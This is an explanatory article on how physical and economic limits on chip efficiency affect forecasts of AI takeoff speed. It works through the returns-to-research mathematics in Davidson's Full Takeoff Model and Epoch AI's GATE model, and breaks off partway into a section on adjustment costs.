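# Hardware efficiency limits in models of AI takeoff

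## What takeoff models measure, and where hardware enters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly useful to matching, and then far exceeding, people at almost all cognitive work. Takeoff models are used to estimate how long that period would last. Most are based on the mathematics of economic growth, with better AI as the product of research and AI doing a rising share of that research. The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Today the term means fast, accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI.

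Physics limits how much computation AI chips can do with a given amount of energy. That limit might slow a takeoff, stop it at a very late stage, or hardly matter. A model's prediction depends on how much of the progress comes from chips rather than algorithms, and on how far chips are from the limit.

Whether a takeoff reaches the limits of hardware efficiency also depends on where the modeller says it starts and ends. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff that continues far past human level is more likely to reach the limit than one that ends there, which may be over while chips still have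 plenty of room to improve.

### Effective compute

"Compute" means computing power, or an amount of computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. Raw FLOP are a poor measure of AI progress, because two developers with identical chips can get very different results. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that researchers have usually defined better software as software that needs less training compute to reach the same capabilities. If a new training method reaches last year's capabilities with a tenth of the computation, software efficiency has risen by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

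This definition assumes that enough extra computation could have substituted for any algorithmic advance, so that a large enough computer running 2020 methods would have produced human-level AI. Davidson adopts this assumption and lists it among the limitations of his framework.

He then writes the effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on computation

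The middle term, FLOP/$, is hardware efficiency per dollar. Since the three terms multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP/$) + g(dollars spent)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs, and that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys grows 1.49-fold, or 0.17 OOMs. Together these imply that training compute grows by 0.71 OOMs a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of fivefold, or 0.7 OOMs. The match is partly coincidental, since the chip series starts in 2023 and the compute series in 2020. By these figures, better chip price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in physical compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

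*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a growth rate for effective compute of roughly tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM), a year. If chips stopped improving, the rate would fall to about 0.83 OOMs a year. Davidson's best guess is that 4 OOMs of effective compute separate AI that can perform 20% of tasks from AI that can perform all of them. Closing that gap would take four years at one OOM a year and about ten months longer at 0.83.

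The calculation gives a short delay, but it assumes that everything else stays fixed, which it won't. Spending cannot grow 3.5-fold every year for long, because the size of the world economy limits it. Once it reaches that limit, more of the growth has to come from software and FLOP/$. The 0.17 figure also reflects progress by human engineers. AI that did chip research could raise it substantially, in which case a limit on chips would cause a delay much longer than ten months.

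### Three feedback loops

Forethought sorts the ways AI can speed up its own improvement into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, which makes AI better at improving algorithms. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and chip-making processes, which run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, factories and power supply. The software loop raises software efficiency in Davidson's product, and the chip technology loop raises FLOP/$. The chip production loop fits less neatly because it increases the quantity of chips, which appears in an equation written in dollars partly as higher spending and partly as lower prices.

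The loops differ most in their delays. A developer can roll out a better algorithm on all its existing chips at once. If the improvement requires training a new frontier model, Forethought estimates a wait of about three months. A better chip design doesn't improve the chips already in data centers, so manufacturers have to fit the new technology into their factories and then produce a large stock of new chips, which takes many months. Building new factories takes years, and so does building data centers. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a data center that draws a gigawatt.

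Even within chip technology, the delays vary. Factories can often start printing a new design from a company such as Nvidia right away, but an advance at ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, is of no use until the improved machines are built and installed. The lag between invention and use is visible in the average performance per dollar of all AI chips sold. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, this average stayed nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation grew to a majority of new spending.

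Forethought expects AI to take over software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software comes first because AI developers can record their own engineers at work and train on the data. Chip technology is harder because much of the semiconductor industry's knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Production also needs capable robots. If this ordering is right, a strong software loop could drive most of a takeoff on existing chips, and the limits of chip technology would matter only afterwards. If the software loop is weak, takeoff has to wait for better chips or more of them.

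### Returns to research

AI may get better at research while the remaining research gets harder, so whether a feedback loop accelerates progress depends on which effect is larger.

Economists describe this contest with the semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives progress but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that steady progress takes ever more research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

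growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, E is the research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research (the total effort over time) doubles. Estimates of r for the US economy as a whole are around 0.3. The figure for computer chips has been far higher, and Davidson estimates it at about 5 for FLOP/$.

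Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and set λ to 1 for simplicity. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency once more, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work. Hence

time for this doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

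With r = 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times the work, and twice the workforce finishes it in 0.71 of the time. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times the work and 1.35 times as long. The dividing line is r = 1, where the extra work and the extra workers cancel out and growth stays exponential. Starting from a first doubling that takes a year, the paths separate quickly:

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling |
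|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| r = 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |

The threshold stays at r = 1, but the pace changes much more gradually on either side of it when parallel researchers duplicate effort and when research depends on experiments as well as on thinking. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the ratio of each doubling time to the last as 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is smaller when these effects are stronger. Their central assumptions imply p = 0.3, so each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last for r = 2, and 1.09 times as long for r = 0.7.

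The condition r > 1 follows from the algebra, but whether a real research field meets it is an open empirical question, and estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI warns that the simple model credits all progress to cognitive labor. If software research also needs large experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need, the model overstates the case for an explosion on fixed hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* traces the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

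### What a limit does to the loops

The r = 2 row of the table cannot continue forever. Its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Every technology has some best attainable efficiency, so a modeller who wants to follow a loop to its end has to include a ceiling on efficiency. Davidson and Houlden, who model software, impose one by subtracting the same small amount from r each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling, where further research yields nothing.

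On this assumption, the ceiling affects progress long before it is reached, because acceleration ends when r falls below 1. Counted in doublings, a loop that begins with r = 2 stops accelerating halfway to the ceiling, while one that begins with r = 1.2 stops after a sixth of the way and slows down over the rest. Davidson and Houlden concede that the straight-line decline is a very specific choice and could be too harsh or too lenient. If r instead held steady until the last few doublings, the same ceiling would not affect most of the climb.

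So a limit can slow progress even while a lot of headroom remains. A nearer limit also lowers the top speed because, as Forethought points out, it leaves progress less time to accelerate.

A limit on the final level, by contrast, caps how capable AI can eventually become, or how much of it can run, and may have no effect on how long takeoff lasts in a model. If takeoff is complete after 4 OOMs of growth in effective compute and the ceiling is 15 OOMs up, the ceiling barely changes the forecast. Arguments about hardware limits often conclude that takeoff must be slow because chips cannot improve forever, but that conclusion also requires a claim about how soon the returns fall.

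A limit can also change which loop dominates. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add the loops' values of r and expect acceleration if the total exceeds 1. Suppose software has r = 0.7 and chip technology has r = 0.5. Neither loop would produce acceleration alone, but together they would, because their total is 1.2. Once chip technology can't be improved further, its r falls to zero, the total returns to 0.7, and progress slows even though software's r is unchanged. Faster growth would then have to come from chip production, which has delays of years. If software's r were 1.5, losing the chip technology loop would slow progress somewhat, but it would still accelerate.

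### Operations per dollar and operations per joule

"Hardware efficiency" can mean FLOP/$ or FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), and the two have different limits. Davidson's product uses FLOP/$ because developers have budgets. FLOP/$ improves when chips use less energy per operation, when they become cheaper to make, or when electricity gets cheaper, as Davidson and colleagues note.

Performance per dollar even improves when a seller cuts its margin. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 chip at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that is about 25% more performance per dollar from the same chip. In the same data, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, without Nvidia's margin.

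Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of AI computation. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.7 × 10¹¹ eight-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations over four years of constant running. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the efficiency of current chips as 10¹³ FLOP/J. At that efficiency, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 36 million joules, powers nearly 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The chip therefore costs roughly fifteen times as much as the power to run it. Cooling and the gap between rated and real performance would lower that ratio, though probably not close to one. FLOP/$ could therefore rise a lot through cheaper manufacturing, even if FLOP/J did not improve.

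The computation that a country or a planet can run per second is limited to its available power multiplied by FLOP/J, even if chips are free. Forethought measures chip limits in FLOP/J so that it can multiply them by estimates of how much energy AI could one day use.

It is also the measure for which physics sets a numerical limit. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports measurements on tiny magnetic memory elements that match this value within experimental error. The limit applies only to operations that erase information, which include nearly all operations on current chips. Forethought estimates that current hardware is roughly six orders of magnitude less efficient than the limit allows.

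The maximum FLOP/$ depends on prices as well as physics. The Landauer limit caps the number of operations that a given amount of energy can support, so it implies a ceiling on FLOP/$ only for a given energy price, and that price could fall. A modeller who sets a maximum FLOP/$ is therefore also guessing what energy and factories will cost in an economy that AI has transformed.

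## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: chip research with falling returns

Davidson's takeoff forecasts come from a simulation he designed called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website, the "playground", where visitors can change the parameters (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). At each time step, the model uses the effective compute in the largest training run to calculate what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. It then updates software efficiency, FLOP/$ and spending for the next step.

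In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, chip research increases FLOP/$. The returns to this research shrink as FLOP/$ rises, and reach zero at the physical limit.

### Measuring the returns

To model how research spending improves chips, Davidson fitted the semi-endogenous growth model to about fifty years of data. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long draft behind his 2023 summary, divides the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research. The result is r, the returns to research.

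| Period | r | Growth of FLOP/$, per year | Growth of cumulative research, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuous growth rates, so 53% a year means a doubling every 1.3 years, and 23% means a doubling every three years. Davidson uses the figure for GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI, as his estimate of current returns. That figure is r = 5.2, which he rounds to 5 in the summary, and it means that FLOP/$ doubles each time cumulative research grows by 14%. For software, he estimates r = 1.25, so a doubling takes 74% more cumulative research.

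Davidson names several weak points in the fit. It credits all growth in FLOP/$ to semiconductor research and assumes that the price of a chip stays constant while its performance rises. He writes that this part of the framework "feels conceptually confused". It is also unclear which research to count. He uses the whole semiconductor industry's budget, about $80 billion in 2022. Counting only AI chip design would leave more room for spending to grow, while adding electronics and materials science to the industry's budget would leave less. He thinks the narrow definition suits the near term, when designers can still adapt existing technology to AI, and the broad one suits the long term, when progress requires new kinds of computing. On that reasoning, the model may be too pessimistic about chips at first and too optimistic later.

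To turn r into a forecast, Davidson must also predict research spending. In his model, spending on chip research grows by about 4% a year until "wake up", when investors and governments recognize AI's potential. Wake up occurs when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Spending then grows by 17% a year, up to a cap of 1% of world output. The 17% is a judgment based on loosely similar cases: US defense research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget grew by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021.

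Faster growth in spending takes a long time to improve chips, because r applies to cumulative research, and each new year's budget is small compared with decades of past work. Davidson calculates that after spending growth switches to 17%, cumulative research takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. If cumulative research grew at the full 17%, FLOP/$ would double in about ten months, but in his forecast it initially doubles about every three years.

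### How the returns fall

Davidson uses the same straight-line decline that he and Houlden later applied to software: r falls by an equal amount for every OOM of progress in FLOP/$ until it reaches zero at the limit. His example is a technology that starts with r = 2 and 6 OOMs of headroom, and has r = 1 after 3 OOMs. In symbols, the rule is

r = r₀ × (1 − x/H)

where r₀ is the starting value, x is the progress so far and H is the headroom at the start, both in OOMs.

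Chip research therefore gets harder in two ways. Even if r stayed at 5.2, each doubling of FLOP/$ would require 14% more cumulative research than the one before. As r falls, that percentage also rises, to 31% when r has halved and 100% when r reaches 1.

Davidson describes this rule in words but does not state the default ceiling in the report, instead referring readers to a table of additional parameters in the playground. He does say that a limit at or above 10²⁵ FLOP/$ makes no significant difference to the results. He puts the price of renting an A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, at $1 an hour for about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that price a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 7.4 OOMs below the 10²⁵ threshold.

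The historical data offer a rough check on the straight-line decline in r. Between the 1970–2008 period and the 2008–2018 period, r fell from 7.1 to 4.3. FLOP/$ rose by about 5.5 OOMs from the midpoint of the first climb to the midpoint of the second, so r lost about 0.5 per OOM. A fall from 5.2 to zero over 7.4 OOMs would be a little steeper, at 0.7 per OOM. Two periods are weak evidence for a trend, and the GPU data, which cover many of the same years, suggest a smaller drop. But these data don't suggest that a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP/$ is too high, so any case for a lower limit has to rest on the physics of chips.

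### When AI does the chip research

Chip researchers need equipment to test materials and designs. Davidson has physical capital do a fixed share of the research, α, while people or AI do the rest. When people do all the cognitive work, the research input is

I = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the equipment and L is the number of researchers. When AI does all of it, the effective compute that runs the AI researchers, C, takes the place of L:

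I = K^α × C^(1−α)

In between, when AI does a fraction f of the cognitive tasks, both appear:

I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

Davidson's best guess for α is 0.3. It comes from data on research of all kinds, in which labor accounts for 65% of costs, or as much as 90% if one classifies certain items differently.

The second equation shows when the chip technology loop accelerates. Suppose FLOP/$ doubles and the stock of chips catches up, so that C doubles too. With the same equipment, the research input rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. The next doubling of FLOP/$ takes 2^(1/5.2), or 1.14, times as much work as the last. It therefore takes 1.14 ÷ 1.62 = 0.70 times as long. In general,

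time for this doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2^(1−α)

and the doublings get faster when 1/r is smaller than 1 − α, which is the same as r(1 − α) > 1.

Davidson's values give 5.2 × 0.7 = 3.6, well above the threshold. Raising α to 0.35 would still leave 3.4. The acceleration would stop only if r fell below 1/0.7, or 1.43. Under the straight-line rule, r reaches that value 73% of the way to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, wherever the ceiling is. Software has far less margin, since its estimated r of 1.25 is only slightly above its threshold of 1.

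Duplicated effort among researchers does little to weaken this result, because its effects mostly cancel out. If doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, then past research was less effective than you would expect from the spending, and r has to be higher to explain the chips it produced. But duplication does lengthen the delay between a surge in spending and better chips.

AI also affects chip research well before taking it over. If effective compute grows by 100% a year, AI's contribution to research growth in the third equation is 0.7 × f × 100%. This exceeds the 17% from human spending once AI does about a quarter of the tasks, or somewhat later if the remaining tasks slow the work.

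### What holds the loop back

The calculation above assumed that better chips replace the old ones at once. The full model keeps track of the world's stock of chips:

next year's computing power = this year's computing power + spending on new chips × FLOP/$

A better design affects only the last term. Suppose the stock equals three years of production when FLOP/$ doubles. Over the next year, the stock would have grown from 3 units to 4 with the old design, but it grows to 5 with the new one. AI researchers then have 25% more computing power than they would have had, rather than the 100% more given by the simple calculation.

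The model also includes an adoption delay, the time between a chip's design and its commercial release, which is one year by default. This default is an average over designs that existing production lines can print and improvements that need a new factory. The model's aggressive setting for the first kind is no delay, and its conservative setting for the second is 2.5 years. A very large jump in efficiency could take longer if the companies that supply chipmaking machines first had to build new factories of their own.

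Growth can't head towards infinity in a finite time if there is any minimum delay between inventing something and deploying it. An outside reviewer of Davidson's draft made this point about software in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, because the model has no deployment lags there, and asked Davidson either to model them or to argue that they would vanish. For chips, the model's one-year delay already prevents such growth. The loop can keep getting faster, but AI researchers always run on chips whose designs are at least a year old.

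Equipment sets another limit. In the equations above, enough AI researchers can make up for any shortage of equipment, which isn't realistic, because a thousand times as many researchers could not get a thousand times as many results from one test line. The full model therefore uses a different formula, a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists one such function each for hardware research, software research, and goods and services. A simplified version with two inputs is

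I = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative, and a more negative ρ makes AI labor a worse substitute for equipment. If K and C both start at 1 and C then grows without limit, the second term vanishes and research speeds up by a factor of α^(1/ρ) at most.

Davidson puts this maximum at about 100 for hardware research, assuming unlimited AI workers and no additional equipment, and calls the figure a "wild guess". The maximum is very sensitive to ρ in the simplified formula. With α = 0.3, a maximum of 100 corresponds to ρ = −0.26. If ρ were −0.5, his best guess for how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the rest of the economy, the maximum would be 11.

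Either cap leaves room for extremely fast research. If people double FLOP/$ in three years, research at 100 times that pace would double it in eleven days, and research at 11 times that pace in about a hundred days. Factories could not keep up with either, so manufacturing would limit the loop well before research equipment did, as long as returns stay near their current level. Davidson therefore considers hardware acceleration less important than software acceleration, and in 2023 he thought it more likely than not that software alone could produce an explosion.

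### The 2023 forecast

With Davidson's best guess for every parameter, takeoff lasts about 5 years. Without AI's contribution to research and the economy, it would last about 12. Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for full automation.

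The simulations also show how fast chips and software improve as full automation approaches. The table gives median doubling times.

| Time before full automation | FLOP/$ doubles in | Software efficiency doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

Chips improve nearly as fast as software, despite the delays. These doubling times imply about seven doublings of FLOP/$ in the last five years before full automation, or 2 OOMs. Another five or so would have come in the fifteen years before that, when FLOP/$ doubled roughly every three years. By full automation, FLOP/$ would therefore have risen through about half of the 7.4 OOMs below Davidson's threshold. Under his rule, r would then be about 2.6, still well above the 1.43 at which acceleration stops. This is only a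 rough reconstruction from medians, but it suggests that takeoff ends before chips get near a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP/$ or higher, which helps explain why such a ceiling makes so little difference.

Davidson's analysis of which parameters matter most supports the same conclusion. He ranks the training compute required for full automation first, followed by the gap between 20% and full automation. Software returns are fourth on his list of seven, and hardware returns aren't on it.

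AI has progressed faster than Davidson's dates assumed. His central assumption was that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP of training with 2020 algorithms, 11.5 OOMs more than the 3 × 10²⁴ used in the largest run he cited. He expected human investment alone to raise effective compute by 0.7 OOMs a year after wake up, slowing to 0.4. At one OOM a year, which Forethought uses as the recent growth rate, AI would close this gap by about 2034, even with no acceleration. Better chips have contributed to the faster growth. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold growth a year since 2023 means that FLOP/$ doubles every 1.7 years, while Davidson's forecast began with a doubling time of three years. The comparison is loose because the two series cover different chips and number formats, but Davidson's forecast erred toward too little progress.

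The outside reviewer had asked for tests of this kind and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. The length of takeoff is harder to test than the dates, because nobody can easily measure when AI passes the 20% mark. Full automation, at least, has not arrived. On November 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

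### Is the current kind of chip near its limit?

Davidson anticipated the objection that today's chip technology is nearing its limits. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he replies that studying the engineering was beyond his scope, and that he extrapolated from the past relationship between research and results. He grants that a closer look might show his forecast to be too high, but doesn't find this obvious. The model already assumes that each doubling takes more research than the last. It also lowers r as chips improve, which a plain extrapolation would not do. Progress might also be faster with a new kind of chip.

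The first two of these points concern how returns decline and give little evidence about where the decline ends. How cautious the straight-line rule is depends on the ceiling assumed. With a ceiling 3 OOMs away, r would fall about two and a half times as fast as with one 7.4 OOMs away.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They added up the energy lost to switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage, and arrived at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Forethought's figure for current chips is 10¹³ FLOP/J. If the two figures are comparable, CMOS efficiency could still rise by a factor of about 470, or 2.7 OOMs.

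This limit is in FLOP/J and Davidson's is in FLOP/$, but the price of electricity lets us convert between them. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity powers 1.7 × 10²³ operations at the CMOS maximum. FLOP/$ could not exceed that even if the chips were free, and Davidson's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 60 times as high. If chips keep costing about fifteen times as much as the power they consume, as they do now, the ceiling is only about 10²² FLOP/$. His finding that the limit barely matters therefore does not apply if chips continue to use CMOS, unless electricity becomes far cheaper.

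The effect of a CMOS ceiling on takeoff is less clear. If the ceiling is at the lower figure, 10²² FLOP/$, which is 2.7 OOMs above the chips of late 2025, and r is 5.2 today, the loop would stop accelerating after 2 OOMs. In the median simulation, chips improve by about that much in the last five years before full automation, so the slowdown would arrive near the end of takeoff. It would matter more afterwards, because Davidson expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly through software but with help from rapid growth in physical compute, and a low ceiling would remove much of that help. If the ceiling is at the higher figure, 1.7 × 10²³, the loop could accelerate for nearly 3 OOMs, and the ceiling would barely affect takeoff itself.

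All of this assumes that returns fall in a straight line, but they could fall more suddenly. Epoch AI warns in its summary of the CMOS paper that returns to research within CMOS may diminish rapidly in the near future if the limits are close. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers. It predicts that, without a new technology, GPU performance will level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That limit is per chip, so manufacturers could still raise FLOP/$ by making the same chip more cheaply.

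A new kind of chip remains possible, but the fitted returns are no evidence for it, because the whole series from 1970 onwards comes from silicon chips. Davidson's own doubts about which research to count also weigh against it. If a successor to CMOS depends on progress across electronics and materials science, the relevant body of research is much larger, and AI money could not expand it as quickly in proportion. Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff includes both fast-disappearing hardware returns and the claim that software progress depends on hardware progress.

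The outside reviewer questioned how the model combines physical compute with better algorithms. Davidson multiplies them, so a better algorithm raises effective compute by the same factor whether the training run is small or large. The reviewer argued that better algorithms gain more from scale, citing a comparison of LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models. In that comparison, each order of magnitude (OOM) of additional compute for a transformer was worth 1.18 OOMs for an LSTM. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, the difference adds up to a factor of about 150, which Davidson's model leaves out.

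The reviewer mainly concluded that the model underestimates algorithms. But if the argument is right, a limit on chips would also matter more than the model implies, because a developer who could not get more compute would lose part of the benefit of each new algorithm. The exponent comes from a single change of architecture, and the reviewer's suggestion that a comparable advance might come every five to ten years is speculative.

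## Epoch AI's GATE model: hardware limits inside a growth economy

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), joins a model of AI development to a standard model of economic growth, so that AI raises output, which pays for more AI. Davidson chooses the growth rate of chip research spending as an input, whereas in GATE that spending competes with everything else the economy could buy.

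In GATE, an imaginary "social planner" makes all investment decisions. By default, the planner knows the whole future course of automation and invests to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. GATE also has an explicit hardware ceiling, and its derivation is published.

### One turn of the loop

World output starts at $110 trillion a year. The planner divides it between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, new AI chips, hardware research and software research. At the start of 2025, each dollar spent on chips buys 10¹⁸ FLOP per year, a figure based on Nvidia's H100. The stock of effective compute, C, then changes as follows:

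change in C per year = C × g(S) − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

S is software efficiency, g(S) is its growth rate, H is hardware efficiency per dollar, and I is spending on new chips, not counting the extra cost of building quickly. H appears only in the last term because better hardware doesn't improve existing chips. The middle term subtracts the 30% of computing power that the model writes off each year.

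The planner splits effective compute between training AI and running it. More training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks, from 10% of them at the start to all of them at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Running a model for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training, so the largest training run only has to reach 10³⁴ effective FLOP for AI to do every task. That is 8.3 OOMs above its starting value. The share of tasks AI can do stays at 10% for the first 2.4 of those OOMs, then rises by about 15 percentage points per OOM.

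The compute left for running AI supplies "digital workers", who join human workers on the tasks that AI can do. Tasks that only people can do limit output. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, unlimited labor on a third of all tasks would multiply the economy's total labor input by only 2.25. The example assumes that tasks substitute for one another slightly better than they do under GATE's default settings. Output still rises, so the planner has more to invest in the next turn.

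### The ceilings on hardware and software

Hardware efficiency follows the semi-endogenous growth model with an extra factor, Λ, for the ceiling:

g(H) = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ

Λ = (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H₀)

R is annual spending on hardware research, H₀ is the starting efficiency and H_max is the ceiling. Software efficiency follows the same equations with its own constants.

| | Hardware | Software |
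|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP per year per dollar of chips | effective FLOP per FLOP |
| Starting value | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Default ceiling | 10²³ | 10⁴ |
| Range offered in the paper | 10²¹ to 10²⁵ | 50 to 10⁸ |
| Initial growth per year | 27.5% | 70% |
| Initial research spending per year | $100 billion | $5 billion |

As H rises, Λ falls from 1 to zero at the ceiling, by the same straight-line rule that Davidson applies to returns.

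Extra research spending has a weak effect on hardware progress in these equations. With the default λ of 0.14, a tenfold increase in the research budget multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by 1.38, from 27.5% to 38% a year. A hundredfold increase raises it to 52%. In GATE, AI speeds up chip research only by making the economy richer, whereas in Davidson's model AI also does the research.

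The published exponents are inconsistent. Epoch AI's documentation lists hardware returns, λ/φ, of 5.2, which is Davidson's estimate. But the paper calculates φ from a λ of 0.4, then cuts λ to 0.14 without adjusting φ, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. The same cut reduces software returns from 1.25 to 0.44. If the simulations use the paper's exponents, chips improve more slowly than the stated returns imply, and the ceiling matters less at any given date.

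#### Where the hardware ceiling comes from

GATE's ceiling is based on the CMOS limit from Ho and colleagues, rounded to 5 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Erdil and colleagues assume that the price of electricity falls from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10²⁴ FLOP/$. They spread this over ten years of use to get 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. The ten-year total is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP/$ above which Davidson found that a limit makes no significant difference.

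The CMOS estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and that an operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. For transistors alone, these ranges together span 3.5 orders of magnitude. Wires are a separate problem, because the charge they need per unit of length has barely fallen in one or two decades, and better insulating materials could probably reduce it fourfold at most. The estimate also excludes reversible circuits, which would recover energy that today's chips lose as heat.

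Less than half of GATE's 5 OOMs of headroom comes from more efficient circuits. Ho and colleagues put the CMOS limit at about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023, or 2.3 OOMs. Cheaper electricity adds one OOM. Another 1.2 OOMs come from a change of number format. The starting value is based on the H100's 16-bit operations, while the ceiling is based on 4-bit operations, which need about a sixteenth of the energy. The remaining half an OOM comes from including the cost of electricity but not the cost of chips at the ceiling.

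Moving to 4-bit arithmetic saves energy where AI models tolerate it, but developers can make that move only once. The paper calculates a 16-bit limit of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J but doesn't use it. Doing so would lower the ceiling to about 10²². A smaller mismatch has the opposite effect, because the ceiling assumes that chips last ten years while the model writes off 30% of them annually. Erdil and colleagues add that some other bottleneck could stop progress before energy efficiency or energy prices reach their limits. They let users move the ceiling by two orders of magnitude either way.

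#### The software ceiling

The software ceiling has much weaker support, and Erdil and colleagues call it "highly speculative". Comparing the training compute of a leading image classifier with a theoretical minimum suggests 10 OOMs of possible improvement. Comparing Davidson's estimate for training human-level AI, 10³⁶ FLOP, with the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain might perform in thirty years suggests 12 OOMs. The default of 4 OOMs comes from the more cautious argument that algorithms improved by about that much in the decade after 2014 and will more likely than not do so again. The paper's text gives the ceiling as 10⁵, but its table and the documentation give 10⁴.

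### Adjustment costs

A ceiling limits how good chips can get. Adjustment costs make it expensive to add computing power quickly, because chip factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight. If x is the computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, then

actual cost ÷ ordinary cost = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

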